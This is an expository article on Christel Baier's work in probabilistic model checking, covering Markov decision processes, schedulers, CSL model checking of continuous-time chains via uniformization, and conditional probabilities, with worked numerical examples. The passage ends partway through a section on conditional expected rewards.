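# Christel Baier's work on probabilistic model checking of Markov chains and decision processes

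## Markov models and the basic computations

Christel Baier is a theoretical computer scientist at TU Dresden who works on probabilistic model checking, which uses a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour to compute whether a requirement holds with the required probability. Ordinary model checking determines whether a failure can happen at all. In the systems Baier studies, failures are often possible because channels lose messages or components break, so she studies how probable a failure is under the worst or best choices that could arise while the system runs.

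At the University of Mannheim, Baier earned a diploma in mathematics (1990), a doctorate in computer science (1994) and the habilitation (1999), the German qualification for a professorship. She then taught in Bonn and moved to her chair in Dresden in 2006. According to TU Dresden's *Christel Baier is the new Dean of the Faculty of Computer Science* (2025), RWTH Aachen University gave her an honorary doctorate in 2022 for pioneering work in probabilistic model checking, and her faculty elected her as its first female dean in January 2025. Nearly all her results are joint work, including a paper on continuous-time Markov chains for which she shared the Jean-Claude Laprie Award in 2023 with Boudewijn Haverkort, Holger Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen.

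### Chains, choices and schedulers

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the present state. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) gives the example of a sender on a noisy radio link. Each transmission gets through with probability 0.9, and if it fails, the sender tries again. Two states, "not delivered" and "delivered", are enough to model this.

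The probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities along it. A first success at the third attempt therefore has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and delivery within three attempts has probability 0.999. An endless series of losses is possible in this model but has probability 0, so delivery is called "almost sure". The probability of ever entering a given set of states, here the set containing only "delivered", is called a reachability probability. Most other questions in the field can be reduced to computing reachability probabilities.

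A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, traces the model to Richard Bellman, who in 1957 considered a machine that produces defective items and breaks down at random, and an owner who must decide when to inspect or repair it. In verification, there is often no such decision-maker. Two processes on a computer may take their steps in either order, a user may press any button, and a modeller may have left out the detail that determines which branch a program takes. Nobody has reliable probabilities for these choices, so the model doesn't assign any.

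A scheduler, also called a policy or strategy, is a rule that chooses the action at each step of an MDP. It may use the whole history of the run and may choose at random. Under a fixed scheduler, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, perhaps an infinite one whose states are histories, and every event has a definite probability. Different schedulers produce different chains, so an event in an MDP has a maximum and a minimum probability instead of a single value.

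Baier's tutorial slides, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, give an example in which two processes compete for a shared resource and an arbiter tosses a fair coin when both are waiting for it. Suppose only process 2 is waiting. If it moves next, it gets the resource within three steps with probability 1. If process 1 moves first and also requests the resource, the arbiter tosses the coin and the probability is 1/2. The model doesn't favour either order, so the answer must include both probabilities.

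Verification uses the maximum probability for a failure and the minimum for a desired event. If the maximum probability of a failure is at most 0.01, that bound holds for every order of steps and every user behaviour in the model. When an engineer can program the controller that makes the choices, the aim is instead to maximise the probability of a desired event or minimise that of a failure. The computation also produces a scheduler that attains this optimum, which can serve as the control strategy.

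### Computing the extreme probabilities

The sender can now choose its effort in a retry model with a single non-goal state and two actions. A light attempt has cost 2 and succeeds with probability 0.5, while a heavy attempt has cost 5 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Failure leads back to the same state. We ignore the costs for now.

For any MDP with a target set B, write x(s) for the highest probability of reaching B from state s, and P(s, a, t) for the probability that action a leads from s to t. These values satisfy three conditions:

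- x(s) = 1 if s is in B;
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to B;
- otherwise x(s) = max over actions a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t).

Each action in a state gives an average of the successors' values, and the state's value is the largest of these averages. For the retry model, the equation is x = max{0.5 + 0.5x, 0.8 + 0.2x}, and its only solution is x = 1.

The equations for maximal reachability probabilities can have more than one solution. Take a state with two actions, where one always returns to the same state and the other reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and a dead end with probability 0.7. The maximal probability x of reaching the goal from this state must satisfy x = max{x, 0.3}, but every number from 0.3 to 1 does so. The true value is 0.3, the least of them. This example contradicts the statement by Baier and colleagues in the 2009 chapter that the solution is unique once the states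 that cannot reach the goal have the value 0. For the iterative method, they instead characterise the maximal probabilities as the least solution with all values between 0 and 1, which avoids this problem.

A linear program finds this least solution exactly. It replaces the maximum by one inequality per action, x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t), keeps the first two conditions and the bounds 0 and 1, and minimises the sum of all x(s). The inequalities make each value at least what the best action yields, and the minimisation removes any excess. In the retry model both inequalities reduce to x ≥ 1. In the waiting example they are x ≥ x and x ≥ 0.3, so the minimum is 0.3, which is the correct value.

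Linear programming solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the model. However, Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues point out in *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* (2018) that in practice it does not scale to large models and iterative methods do better. The most common of these is value iteration, which starts with the value 1 in the target and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from its successors. For the retry model, the first round gives max{0.5, 0.8} = 0.8, the second gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the third gives 0.992, so the distance to 1 shrinks by a factor of five each round.

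After n rounds the value is exactly the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps. That explains why the values can only rise, and why they approach the least solution and no other. With the minimum over actions in place of the maximum, the same procedure gives the lowest probabilities:

| Attempts allowed | Highest probability of success | Lowest probability of success |
|---|---|---|
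| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.875 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 |

The columns have the same value in the last row because even a sender that makes only light attempts eventually succeeds. The usual programs stop iterating when no value changes by more than a small threshold, so they can stop far from the limit if the values converge slowly.

### Why the scheduler needs no memory

A scheduler can use the entire history, and there are infinitely many schedulers, but the equation needs only one choice per state. This is because the probabilities of what happens after the run enters a state depend on that state and on later choices, not on how the run got there. An action that is best on the first visit is still best on later visits. Choosing between actions at random does not help either, since an average of several values cannot exceed the largest of them. Some memoryless scheduler,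 which fixes one action per state, therefore does as well as any other scheduler. A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless schedulers, so one of them attains the highest probability.

This fact also supports a second iterative method, policy iteration. It starts with any memoryless scheduler, computes its probabilities by solving linear equations, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until there is none.

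A scheduler that chooses actions attaining the computed value in every state may still not be optimal. Suppose the retry model also has a free waiting action. The value of the state is still 1, and waiting attains it in the equation (x = x), as do the two attempts, but a sender that always waits never reaches the goal. In their 2018 handbook chapter, Baier and colleagues therefore require that the chosen actions also make progress towards the target.

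### Expected costs

A reward is a number attached to a step or a state and added up along a run. It may stand for energy, money or time, and where less is better the literature usually writes "cost". The standard question is the expected cost of reaching a goal. With C(s, a) for the cost of action a in state s, the expected cost e(s) is 0 in the goal, and elsewhere

e(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σₜ P(s, a, t) · e(t) ],

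or the same with a maximum for the worst case. The linear program and the iterative methods carry over with small changes.

In the retry model, using only light attempts gives e = 2 + 0.5e, so e = 4, an average of two attempts at 2 each. Using only heavy attempts gives e = 5 + 0.2e, so e = 6.25, an average of 1.25 attempts at 5 each. These are the minimum and maximum over all schedulers. The minimum can be checked directly, since a heavy attempt followed, if it fails, by only light ones averages 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8, which is more than 4.

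Heavy attempts are more likely to succeed within any fixed number of tries, but light attempts use fewer resources on average. Neither the success probability nor the average resource use gives the budget needed for, say, a 95% chance of success, which is a quantile.

By convention, the handbook chapter assigns infinite cost to runs that miss the goal. The highest expected cost is then finite exactly when every scheduler reaches the goal with probability 1. The free waiting action would raise it from 6.25 to infinity, because one scheduler waits for ever.

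Memoryless schedulers also suffice for expected costs, but not when a requirement limits the total cost. Baier and colleagues note that the scheduler must then keep track of the cost so far. For example, a sender with 2 units left can make only a light attempt, even if another choice would be better with 20 units left.

### Richer requirements

Many requirements concern the order of events over a whole run, such as "every waiting process eventually enters" or "after each failure there is a repair before the next start". Engineers write them in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The standard method translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a finite device that reads the labels of the visited states in order and stores in its own state as much of the history as the requirement needs. One then builds a product model whose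 states are pairs of a model state and an automaton state. The product keeps the model's probabilities, and the automaton must be deterministic so that each step has a definite successor pair. Luca de Alfaro proved that under every scheduler almost every run ends up in an end component, a set of states together with actions that never lead out of it and that connect each of its states to every other. The highest probability of satisfying the requirement equals the highest probability of reaching an end component of the product that satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition, which is again a reachability problem. A memoryless scheduler for the product corresponds to a finite-memory scheduler for the original model. The automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Baier and colleagues regard this as often tolerable because useful formulas tend to be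 short compared with the models.

### The line of descent

Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis worked out how hard it is to check that a program meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. Their 1988 paper, *Verifying temporal properties of finite-state probabilistic programs*, gives an exponential-time algorithm for sequential programs, modelled as Markov chains, and shows that concurrent programs require doubly exponential time in general because of their schedulers. The 1995 journal version, *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, shows that this growth comes from the specification and that the running time is only quadratic in the size of the program.

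Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, introduced probability thresholds below 1 into the logic itself. Their formulas can express the requirement that a service follow a request within two seconds with probability at least 98%, and their algorithms check such formulas on Markov chains with a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. The chains move in discrete time steps and have no nondeterministic choices. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, extended two such logics to systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices, and kept the running time polynomial in the size of the system.

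Taking the worst case over all schedulers is sometimes too severe, a problem that Baier's early work with Marta Kwiatkowska addresses. In the retry model with a waiting action, the lowest probability of ever reaching the goal is 0, because one scheduler waits for ever. The equivalent scheduler in a concurrent program never gives a turn to a process that is ready to run. Few real systems behave like that, but including such a scheduler in the model rules out any guarantee that something good eventually happens. Fairness excludes schedulers that ignore an option for ever. Under a fair scheduler, the sender keeps making attempts until one succeeds. Each attempt has at least an even chance of success, so the lowest probability of reaching the goal rises from 0 to 1.

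Baier and Kwiatkowska (1998), in *Model Checking for a Probabilistic Branching Time Logic with Fairness*, built fairness into a logic for requirements such as "every request is eventually granted with probability at least p". They gave its formulas three meanings, a standard one and two that consider only fair resolutions of the choices, and an algorithm that checks them under fairness. A result proved under fairness holds for a real system only if that system schedules its processes fairly, which someone has to establish separately.

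In a companion paper, *On the Verification of Qualitative Properties of Probabilistic Processes under Fairness Constraints* (1998), Baier and Kwiatkowska studied requirements that must hold with probability 1. They showed that Amir Pnueli's α-fairness is the only complete notion of fairness, meaning that whenever such a requirement is valid, every fair run satisfies it.

Ten years later Baier and Katoen published *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), a textbook of nearly a thousand pages that starts with systems without probabilities and covers Markov chains and MDPs in its tenth and last chapter.

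## Timed requirements on continuous-time Markov chains

The models described so far count steps without specifying how long each one lasts. That is enough for a requirement such as "delivered within three attempts", but "no failure within three hours" needs a model of time. Reliability engineers commonly use continuous-time Markov chains (CTMCs), which stay in each state for a random, exponentially distributed time. *Model-Checking Algorithms for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2003), by Baier, Boudewijn Haverkort, Holger Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen, presents a logic for timed and long-run requirements on these chains and efficient algorithms for checking them.

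### Rates and exponential delays

In a CTMC, each transition from state s to state s′ has a rate R(s, s′), and the rates out of s add up to the exit rate E(s). The chain leaves s within time t with probability 1 − e^(−E(s)t), so its mean stay there is 1/E(s). When it leaves, it moves to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/E(s).

One example in the paper is a computer with three processors that do the same work and a voter that outputs the majority result. Each processor fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, or once in 100 hours on average. The voter fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and a failed processor is repaired at a rate of 1 per hour. While everything works, the exit rate is 3 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.031, so the mean stay in that state is about 32 hours. With one processor down, the exit rate is 2 × 0.01 + 0.001 + 1 = 1.021, and the repair comes before any further failure with probability 1/1.021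 ≈ 0.979.

Exponential delays are memoryless, so after an hour of waiting, the remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start. The current state therefore determines the probabilities of all future behaviour, and the model needs no clocks. This is a strong assumption, since real components wear out and time-outs expire after a fixed delay. Under the exponential model, a repair that takes one hour on average takes more than three hours in about 5% of cases, which may be wrong for a given workshop. A modeller can approximate a fixed delay more closely with a sequence of n exponential phases, each with 1/n of the mean delay. The standard deviation then falls to 1/√n of the mean, but every phase adds states.

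### Continuous stochastic logic

Aziz, Sanwal, Singhal and Brayton introduced continuous stochastic logic (CSL) in 1996, and Baier and her co-authors added an operator for long-run behaviour. Their version has two probabilistic operators, P for the probability of a set of runs and S for the long-run share of time. Here is a formula of each kind:

- P≥0.98 [ waiting U≤1 answered ]
- S≥0.98 [ available ]

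With time in seconds, the first formula means that the probability is at least 0.98 that an answer arrives within one second and the request is waiting until then. U stands for "until". The second formula means that the system is available at least 98% of the time in the long run.

Formulas can also contain one another. *Performance Evaluation and Model Checking Join Forces* (2010), an article by the same four authors in *Communications of the ACM*, gives an example that one can write as

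P>0.5 [ legal U≤25 P≥1 [ □≤10 safe ] ],

where □≤10 means "throughout the next 10 seconds". It holds if, with probability above one half, the system passes only through legal states and within 25 seconds reaches a state from which it almost surely stays safe for another 10. The inner condition is stricter than it looks. An exponential delay can be arbitrarily short, so if any path leads to an unsafe state, the chain has a positive probability of taking it within 10 seconds. Only states from which no unsafe state is reachable satisfy the condition.

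Aziz and colleagues had proved that CSL model checking is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right verdict. The probabilities are finite sums of terms η · e^δ, where η and δ are algebraic numbers, the roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem implies that such a sum can equal a rational threshold only if its exponential terms cancel. Otherwise, computing the sum to enough digits shows whether it lies above or below the threshold. Zhang, Jansen and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification*, call the resulting procedure impractical and note that its complexity may be worse than exponential in the size of the formula. Baier and colleagues instead approximated the probabilities to a precision chosen in advance, giving up the guarantee of an exact verdict.

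### From the inside out

The algorithm starts with the innermost subformulas and finds the set of states that satisfy each one. Labels such as "safe" come with the model, "not" takes the complement of a set, and "and" takes an intersection. When the algorithm reaches a P or S operator, it can treat the formulas inside as labels.

For S, it first finds the bottom components of the chain, which are sets of states that can all reach one another and that no run ever leaves. Every run of a finite chain ends up in one of them with probability 1. Within a component, the long-run shares π(s) add up to 1 and satisfy a balance equation for each state:

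π(s) · E(s) = Σₛ′ π(s′) · R(s′, s).

The left side is the rate at which the chain leaves s in the long run, and the right side is the rate at which it enters s. For each component, the algorithm solves these linear equations, adds up the shares of the states that satisfy the inner formula, and weights the total by the probability of reaching the component. That probability comes from linear equations like those for reachability in ordinary Markov chains.

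If the voter never fails and a technician repairs one processor at a time, the balance equations give long-run shares of 0.9703 for three working processors and 0.0291 for two, so at least two work 99.94% of the time. If the voter can fail and nobody repairs it, the only bottom component is the state with a broken voter, so the long-run share drops to 0 however reliable the processors are.

An until formula without a time limit is an ordinary reachability problem. With a limit, let x(s, t) be the probability that a run from s satisfies Φ U≤t Ψ. This is 1 if Ψ holds in s, and 0 if neither Φ nor Ψ does. In all other states,

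x(s, t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σₛ′ R(s, s′) · e^(−E(s)u) · x(s′, t − u) du.

Here u is the time of the first jump. The first two factors give the probability density of a jump to s′ at time u, and the last is the probability of meeting the requirement from s′ in the remaining time. If the only transition out of s leads to a Ψ-state at rate 2, the integral is 1 − e^(−2t). In a large chain, direct integration is laborious because each state has an unknown function of time that depends on the functions of its successors.

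Baier and colleagues avoid the integral by changing the chain. A run has met the requirement once it enters a Ψ-state, and has failed once it enters a state where neither formula holds. Nothing that happens afterwards matters, so the algorithm makes these states absorbing by removing all transitions out of them. A run of the original chain then satisfies Φ U≤t Ψ exactly when the corresponding run of the changed chain is in a Ψ-state at time t. The algorithm therefore only needs the probability of being in a Ψ-state at that one moment. Performance analysts call this kind of calculation transient analysis and already had good methods for it.

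A time window from a to b, with a greater than 0, takes two such computations. The first covers the time up to a, when the run must stay in Φ-states, so only the states that violate Φ are absorbing. The second starts from the resulting distribution and covers the remaining b − a. Zhang and colleagues correct a detail of the 2003 treatment, which did not distinguish windows that include time 0 from windows that begin just after it. A start state that satisfies Ψ but not Φ meets the requirement only if the window includes time 0.

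### Uniformization

Let Q be the matrix with the rates R(s, s′) off the diagonal and −E(s) on it, and let the row vector π(t) hold the probability of each state at time t. Then π(t) = π(0) · e^(Qt). Summing the power series of this matrix exponential directly adds positive and negative terms, and the rounding errors can be larger than the result.

Uniformization replaces the different exit rates by a single clock. One picks a rate q at least as large as every exit rate and forms

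U = I + Q/q,

where I is the identity matrix. All entries of U are between 0 and 1 and each row adds up to 1, so U describes a Markov chain with discrete steps. The clock ticks at rate q, and at every tick the chain moves according to U. States with a low exit rate mostly stay where they are. The number of ticks up to time t has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, so

π(t) = Σₖ e^(−qt) · (qt)ᵏ/k! · π(0) · Uᵏ, with k = 0, 1, 2, …

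No term is negative, so the terms cannot cancel each other. A program repeatedly multiplies a vector by U, without computing the powers of U. It can stop after term K because the error is at most the probability of more than K ticks, which it can compute beforehand. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as numerically stable and able to handle chains with millions of states.

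For the triple-redundant computer, the question is whether at least two processors and the voter work throughout three hours with probability at least 0.99. The states in which fewer than two processors or no voter work become a single absorbing failure state, and two working states remain. Their exit rates are 0.031 and 1.021, so q = 1.021 will do and the expected number of ticks is 3.063. At each tick, the fully working computer stays as it is with probability 0.9696, loses a processor with probability 0.0294 and fails with probability 0.0010. With one processor down, it recovers with probability 0.9794 and fails with probability 0.0206. The first terms of the sum are:

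| Ticks | Probability of this many ticks in 3 hours | Probability of no failure after them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0467 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1432 | 0.9990 |
| 2 | 0.2193 | 0.9975 |
| 3 | 0.2239 | 0.9959 |

The probability of more than 13 ticks is below 0.000005, so the sum can stop at term 13. After three hours, the computer is fully working with probability 0.9686 and has one processor down with probability 0.0272. These probabilities add up to 0.9958, so the requirement holds.

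Most of the remaining risk comes from the voter, which fails within three hours with probability 0.0030. The total failure probability over that period is 0.0042. The requirement stops holding after about 6.7 hours, when the probability of uninterrupted service falls below 0.99.

A truncated sum may not show whether a requirement holds if the threshold is very close to the true value. The sum up to term 13 is about 0.995811, and the exact value could be up to 0.000005 higher. If the threshold were 0.995812, this sum would not settle whether the requirement holds. A few more terms would settle it, but no fixed precision is enough for every threshold. In a nested formula, misjudging one state in an inner formula can also change the outer probability by far more than the original error.

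### What the computation costs

The worst-case running time is O(|Φ| · (M q t + N³)), where |Φ| is the length of the formula, M the number of transitions, q the uniformization rate, t the largest time limit in the formula and N the number of states. Each multiplication by U takes about M operations, and the number of multiplications needed grows in proportion to qt. The N³ term comes from solving the linear equations by elimination.

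The product qt is a problem when a model combines fast events with a long time limit. Analyzing even the triple-redundant computer over a year takes about 9,000 multiplications. If the model also included messages that take a millisecond, the count would rise to tens of billions.

The number of states is usually the harder obstacle, because it can grow exponentially with the number of components. Lumping reduces it by merging equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and, for every group of merged states, the same total rate into that group. For example, if a system has 20 identical processors, it makes no difference which ones are down, so a model only has to record how many are. This reduces 1,048,576 combinations to 21. Baier and colleagues proved that a form of lumping preserves the truth of every formula in their logic, so a program can check the small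 chain instead of the large one.

Exact lumping requires exactly equal rates, whereas engineers estimate failure rates from data. Spork and colleagues therefore allow related states to differ by ε in their transition probabilities and by a factor of up to e^δ in their exit rates. They proved that the probabilities of reaching a goal by time t then differ by at most

1 − e^(−qt(e^δ(1+ε) − 1)).

This bound is valid but can be very loose. If all rates of the triple-redundant computer rise by 1%, it allows the three-hour failure probability to change by 0.03, while the real change is about 0.00005. The bound also tends to 1 as t grows, even when the real difference goes to 0. For changes in the exit rates alone, the paper derives an exact formula and sharper bounds. There is no similar guarantee for long-run results, since states that are close in this sense can have completely different long-run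 behaviour.

Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026), in *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, take a given grouping of states, which may be far from equivalent, and choose rates for the merged chain. They average the waiting times in each group rather than the rates. In their example, two states with exit rates of 2 and 8 per hour have mean waits of 1/2 and 1/8 hour, which average to 5/16 hour and give a rate of 3.2, whereas averaging the rates would give 5. Merging lowers the probability of eventually reaching the goal from the slower state from 0.875 to 0.833. They bound such errors for every time limit without solving the original chain, and they proved the bounds in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

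Simulation avoids building the state space. It generates random runs and counts how many meet the requirement, which works well when there is a finite time limit but poorly for rare events. Estimating the computer's failure probability of 0.0042 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 24,000 runs. Uniformization gave five correct decimal places after 13 multiplications of a very short vector.

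### Several deadlines in a row

The CSL of Aziz and colleagues also has chained until formulas, such as "a until b until c" with a time window for each change. Biologists can use them to describe oscillations, in which a protein's concentration goes from high to medium to low and back within given times. The 2003 algorithm handles only a single until.

The original decision procedure covered chains of untils, but Jansen (2011), in *Erratum to: Model-checking continuous-time Markov chains by Aziz et al.*, showed that it computes wrong probabilities for some of them. In a four-state example, it gives 0.000918 instead of the correct 0.00214. The procedure wrongly accepts runs that switch from b back to a, and wrongly rejects runs that reach c in time but leave it before the window closes. Jansen fixed the calculation by adding copies of states that record whether the change from a to b has already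 happened, and the proof of decidability still holds with the corrected matrices.

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into an efficient algorithm. They combine the chain with a small automaton that tracks which part of the formula a run has reached, as in the product model for temporal logic on MDPs. In the product, a run cannot return to an earlier part undetected, and a sequence of transient analyses gives the probability. For a formula with k parts and a finite last deadline b, the running time is O(k M q b), which is linear in k.

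### Joining performance evaluation with model checking

Performance analysts had used Markov chains for decades before the logic existed. *Performance Evaluation and Model Checking Join Forces* argues that performance analysis and verification each leave out half of the question. A typical performance model of the internet's TCP protocol ignores sequence numbers and gives the mean throughput, assuming that packets arrive correctly, while a typical correctness model shows that all packets eventually arrive but gives no delays. Analysts cannot simply combine the two results, because the models are different and possibly unrelated.

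They proposed a single model for both analyses. Performance analysts had often devised a new algorithm for each new measure. With a logic, they can write each measure as a formula and use the same algorithm for all of them. The program hides the computation, so users need no expertise in numerical methods, but it also hides numerical errors. One of the article's cases is FireWire, a standard for connecting home electronics, in which devices toss coins to elect a leader. Probabilistic model checking showed that a biased coin speeds up the election, which a check of correctness alone would have missed.

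Many groups have since used the approach. *Probabilistic Model Checking: Applications and Trends* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes CTMC studies of optical networks, attacks on the Domain Name System and reactions inside cells. It also notes that, for safety-critical systems, engineers prefer CTMCs to discrete-time chains when a standard limits the failure rate over a period.

A CTMC cannot represent open choices, which the 2010 article treats as a practical problem. For example, a website may send each request to the server with the shortest queue, but this rule doesn't determine what happens when two queues are equally short. Some performance tools report the gap, while others fill it with probabilities without telling the user, so the result depends on an assumption that may not hold for the finished system. An MDP avoids this by keeping both options, but the authors considered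 the continuous-time case much less developed than the discrete one. With Ernst Moritz Hahn, they returned to the subject in *Model checking for performability* (2013), an overview that covers rewards and open choices as well as CSL.

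## Conditional probabilities, conditional rewards and quantiles

Engineers often want to know how a system behaves under a given condition, such as how likely a task is to finish on time if no component fails, or what repairs cost once a failure has occurred. In a Markov chain, the conditional probability of an event is the probability that the event and the condition both occur, divided by the probability of the condition. In an MDP, this quotient depends on the scheduler, and dividing the largest numerator by the largest denominator generally doesn't give the largest quotient.

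As an example, a delivery robot has a choice of two routes. It may finish and report, report without finishing, or do neither.

| Route | Finishes and reports | Reports without finishing | Goes silent | Probability of finishing, given a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The slow route has both the highest probability of finishing and reporting, 0.6, and the highest probability of reporting, 1, so its conditional probability of finishing given a report is 0.6. The fast route's is higher, at 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. It completes only half as many deliveries, but most of its failures go unreported and so are not counted.

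A scheduler can therefore raise a conditional probability by making the condition fail in runs that would lower it. Märcker, Baier and colleagues (2017) give an example for minimal probabilities in *Computing Conditional Probabilities*. A run enters state F with probability 0.2 and otherwise goes straight to G. In F, the scheduler can choose an action that keeps the run away from G. The minimal probability of F given G is then 0, although a fifth of all runs visit F. In the robot example, 0.75 is a valid upper bound for someone who has received a report and doesn't know the route, but maximising the conditional probability would be a bad goal for the robot.

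### Rescaling and reset

In 2008, Miguel Andrés and Peter van Rossum presented the first algorithm for conditional probabilities in MDPs. It went through combinations of memoryless schedulers and took exponential time. Andrés later suspected that the problem was inherently hard. In *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently* (2014), Baier, Joachim Klein, Sascha Klüppelholz and Steffen Märcker showed that it can be solved in polynomial time when the event and the condition are both reachability events.

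For Markov chains, they build the condition into the model by rescaling its probabilities. Let h(s) be the probability of reaching the condition set from state s. Until a run reaches that set, the new chain moves from s to t with probability

P′(s, t) = P(s, t) · h(t)/h(s),

and afterwards it uses the original probabilities. States with h = 0 disappear. On the fast route, h is 0.4 at the start and 1 after a report, so the probability of finishing and reporting becomes 0.3 · 1/0.4 = 0.75. Ordinary probabilities in the new chain equal conditional probabilities in the old one, whatever the event, so one rescaled chain can answer many questions about the same condition. It also gives conditional expected rewards.

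Baier and colleagues tested rescaling on a protocol that sends a file in 128 fragments over lossy channels, with up to 10 retries per fragment. For three queries, rescaling took 24.7, 18.7 and 11.7 seconds, while computing the quotient of two probabilities took 58.7, 39.2 and 14.9 seconds.

Rescaling fails for MDPs because h depends on the scheduler. For MDPs, the reset method first simplifies what happens once the robot has finished or reported. If it has already finished, a later report adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator. This cannot lower a quotient of at most 1, so the scheduler should maximise the probability of a report. If it has already reported, the denominator is fixed, so the scheduler should maximise the probability of finishing. Both are ordinary reachability problems, and the method uses their solutions to replace the rest of the run with a single random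 step that has three possible results: the robot both finishes and reports, only reports, or never reports.

The second step sends every run that misses the condition back to the start. For the fast route, the probability x of eventually finishing and reporting then satisfies x = 0.3 + 0.6x, so x = 0.75. The slow route has no silent runs, so its probability stays at 0.6. The maximum over both routes is an ordinary reachability probability in the new MDP and equals the maximal conditional probability in the old one. The reset has the same effect as repeating an experiment until the condition holds and only then recording the result.

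Some runs miss the condition without reaching a dead end, for example by cycling forever. The method therefore adds an optional return to the start in states where a scheduler could avoid a decision indefinitely. The new MDP is only a constant factor larger than the original, so linear programming solves it in polynomial time. An optimal scheduler for the original MDP only has to remember whether either event has already occurred. The automaton construction for temporal logic extends the method to richer events. A minimal conditional probability is 1 minus the maximum for the opposite event.

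The group computed the maximal probability of four collisions, given at least two, in a five-million-state model of a wireless network protocol. This took 165 seconds, compared with 13 and 19 seconds for the maximal unconditional probabilities of the two events.

### Slow convergence and a way around it

In their 2017 evaluation, Märcker and colleagues used three Markov chains and two MDPs from the benchmark suite of the probabilistic model checker PRISM. They combined simple reachability patterns with general temporal formulas, which gave 190 runs for each chain instance and 79 for each MDP instance. Rescaling was faster than both the quotient and the reset on chains. On MDPs, the reset often took about as long as computing the probability that both events occur.

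Their new PRISM implementation took a total of 45 seconds on each protocol, while the 2014 prototype had taken 3,515 seconds on the file-transfer protocol and 241 on the wireless protocol. Storm, a newer model checker, took 4 seconds on the file-transfer protocol and 26 on the wireless protocol. Part of its lead came from its equation solver, since it took 228 seconds on the file-transfer protocol when it used the same solver as PRISM.

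The evaluation also found that the reset can have convergence problems. Suppose the condition holds in only one run in a million, and three quarters of those runs reach the goal. After the reset, the equation is x = 0.00000075 + 0.999999x, whose solution is 0.75. The first round of value iteration moves from 0 to 0.00000075. A program that stops when the change is below 0.000001 would stop there and return almost 0.

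Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid these loops. To find out whether the maximal conditional probability exceeds a number λ, they compute

V(λ) = max over schedulers of [ P(both events) − λ · P(condition) ].

V(λ) is positive exactly when some scheduler has a quotient above λ. The maximum must exclude schedulers under which the condition has probability 0, since their value would be 0 for every λ. For a fixed λ, computing V(λ) is an expected-reward problem on a model without added loops, and it takes linear time on an acyclic MDP.

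The program then searches for the λ at which V is 0, halving the interval at each step. In the robot example, V(0.5) = 0.1, so the answer is higher than 0.5. At λ = 0.75 the fast route scores 0.3 − 0.75 · 0.4 = 0 and the slow route scores −0.15, so the answer is 0.75. A search rarely hits the exact value, but 20 halvings give an accuracy of one in a million.

The search can often stop sooner, once the program finds a scheduler that is best at both ends of an interval. For a fixed scheduler, the expression is linear in λ, so this scheduler is best everywhere in the interval, and the program computes its quotient directly.

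Češka and colleagues compared the methods on 318 benchmarks, with a time limit of ten minutes each. With ordinary floating-point numbers, the reset gave wrong results (relative errors above 0.1%) on 171 benchmarks, while the best version of the new method gave none. With exact fractions, where convergence is not an issue, the reset timed out on 60 benchmarks and the new method on 9. Without the early stop, the new method would have timed out on 106, more than the reset.

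The speed-ups vary a lot. When the task was only to compare the conditional probability with a threshold, the new method was more than twice as fast on many models in exact arithmetic and faster by orders of magnitude on some acyclic ones. In runtime monitoring, it was between 3 and 16 times as fast on average. In one experiment, on a family of a million Markov chains that model a simple cipher, the new method took less than a second and the reset took two minutes. In exact arithmetic both took less than a second, so the reset's problem was numerical, at least in that case.

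### Conditional expected rewards

Baier's group had already used threshold tests of this kind for a harder problem. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein, Klüppelholz and Sascha Wunderlich, 2017) studies quantities such as the longest expected running time of a program, given that it terminates, and the highest expected repair cost, given that a certain failure occurs.

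One of their examples shows why the scheduler needs to count. A run takes one of two branches with probability 1/2 each. On the first branch it earns 1 and reaches the goal. On the second, the scheduler can stop, which leads to the goal without further reward, or continue. Continuing earns 1, but with probability 1/2 the run then fails for good. The expected reward, given that the run reaches the goal, depends on how often the scheduler continues before it stops:

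| Continues before stopping | Conditional expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.222 |
| 4 | 1.176 |
| never stops | 1 |

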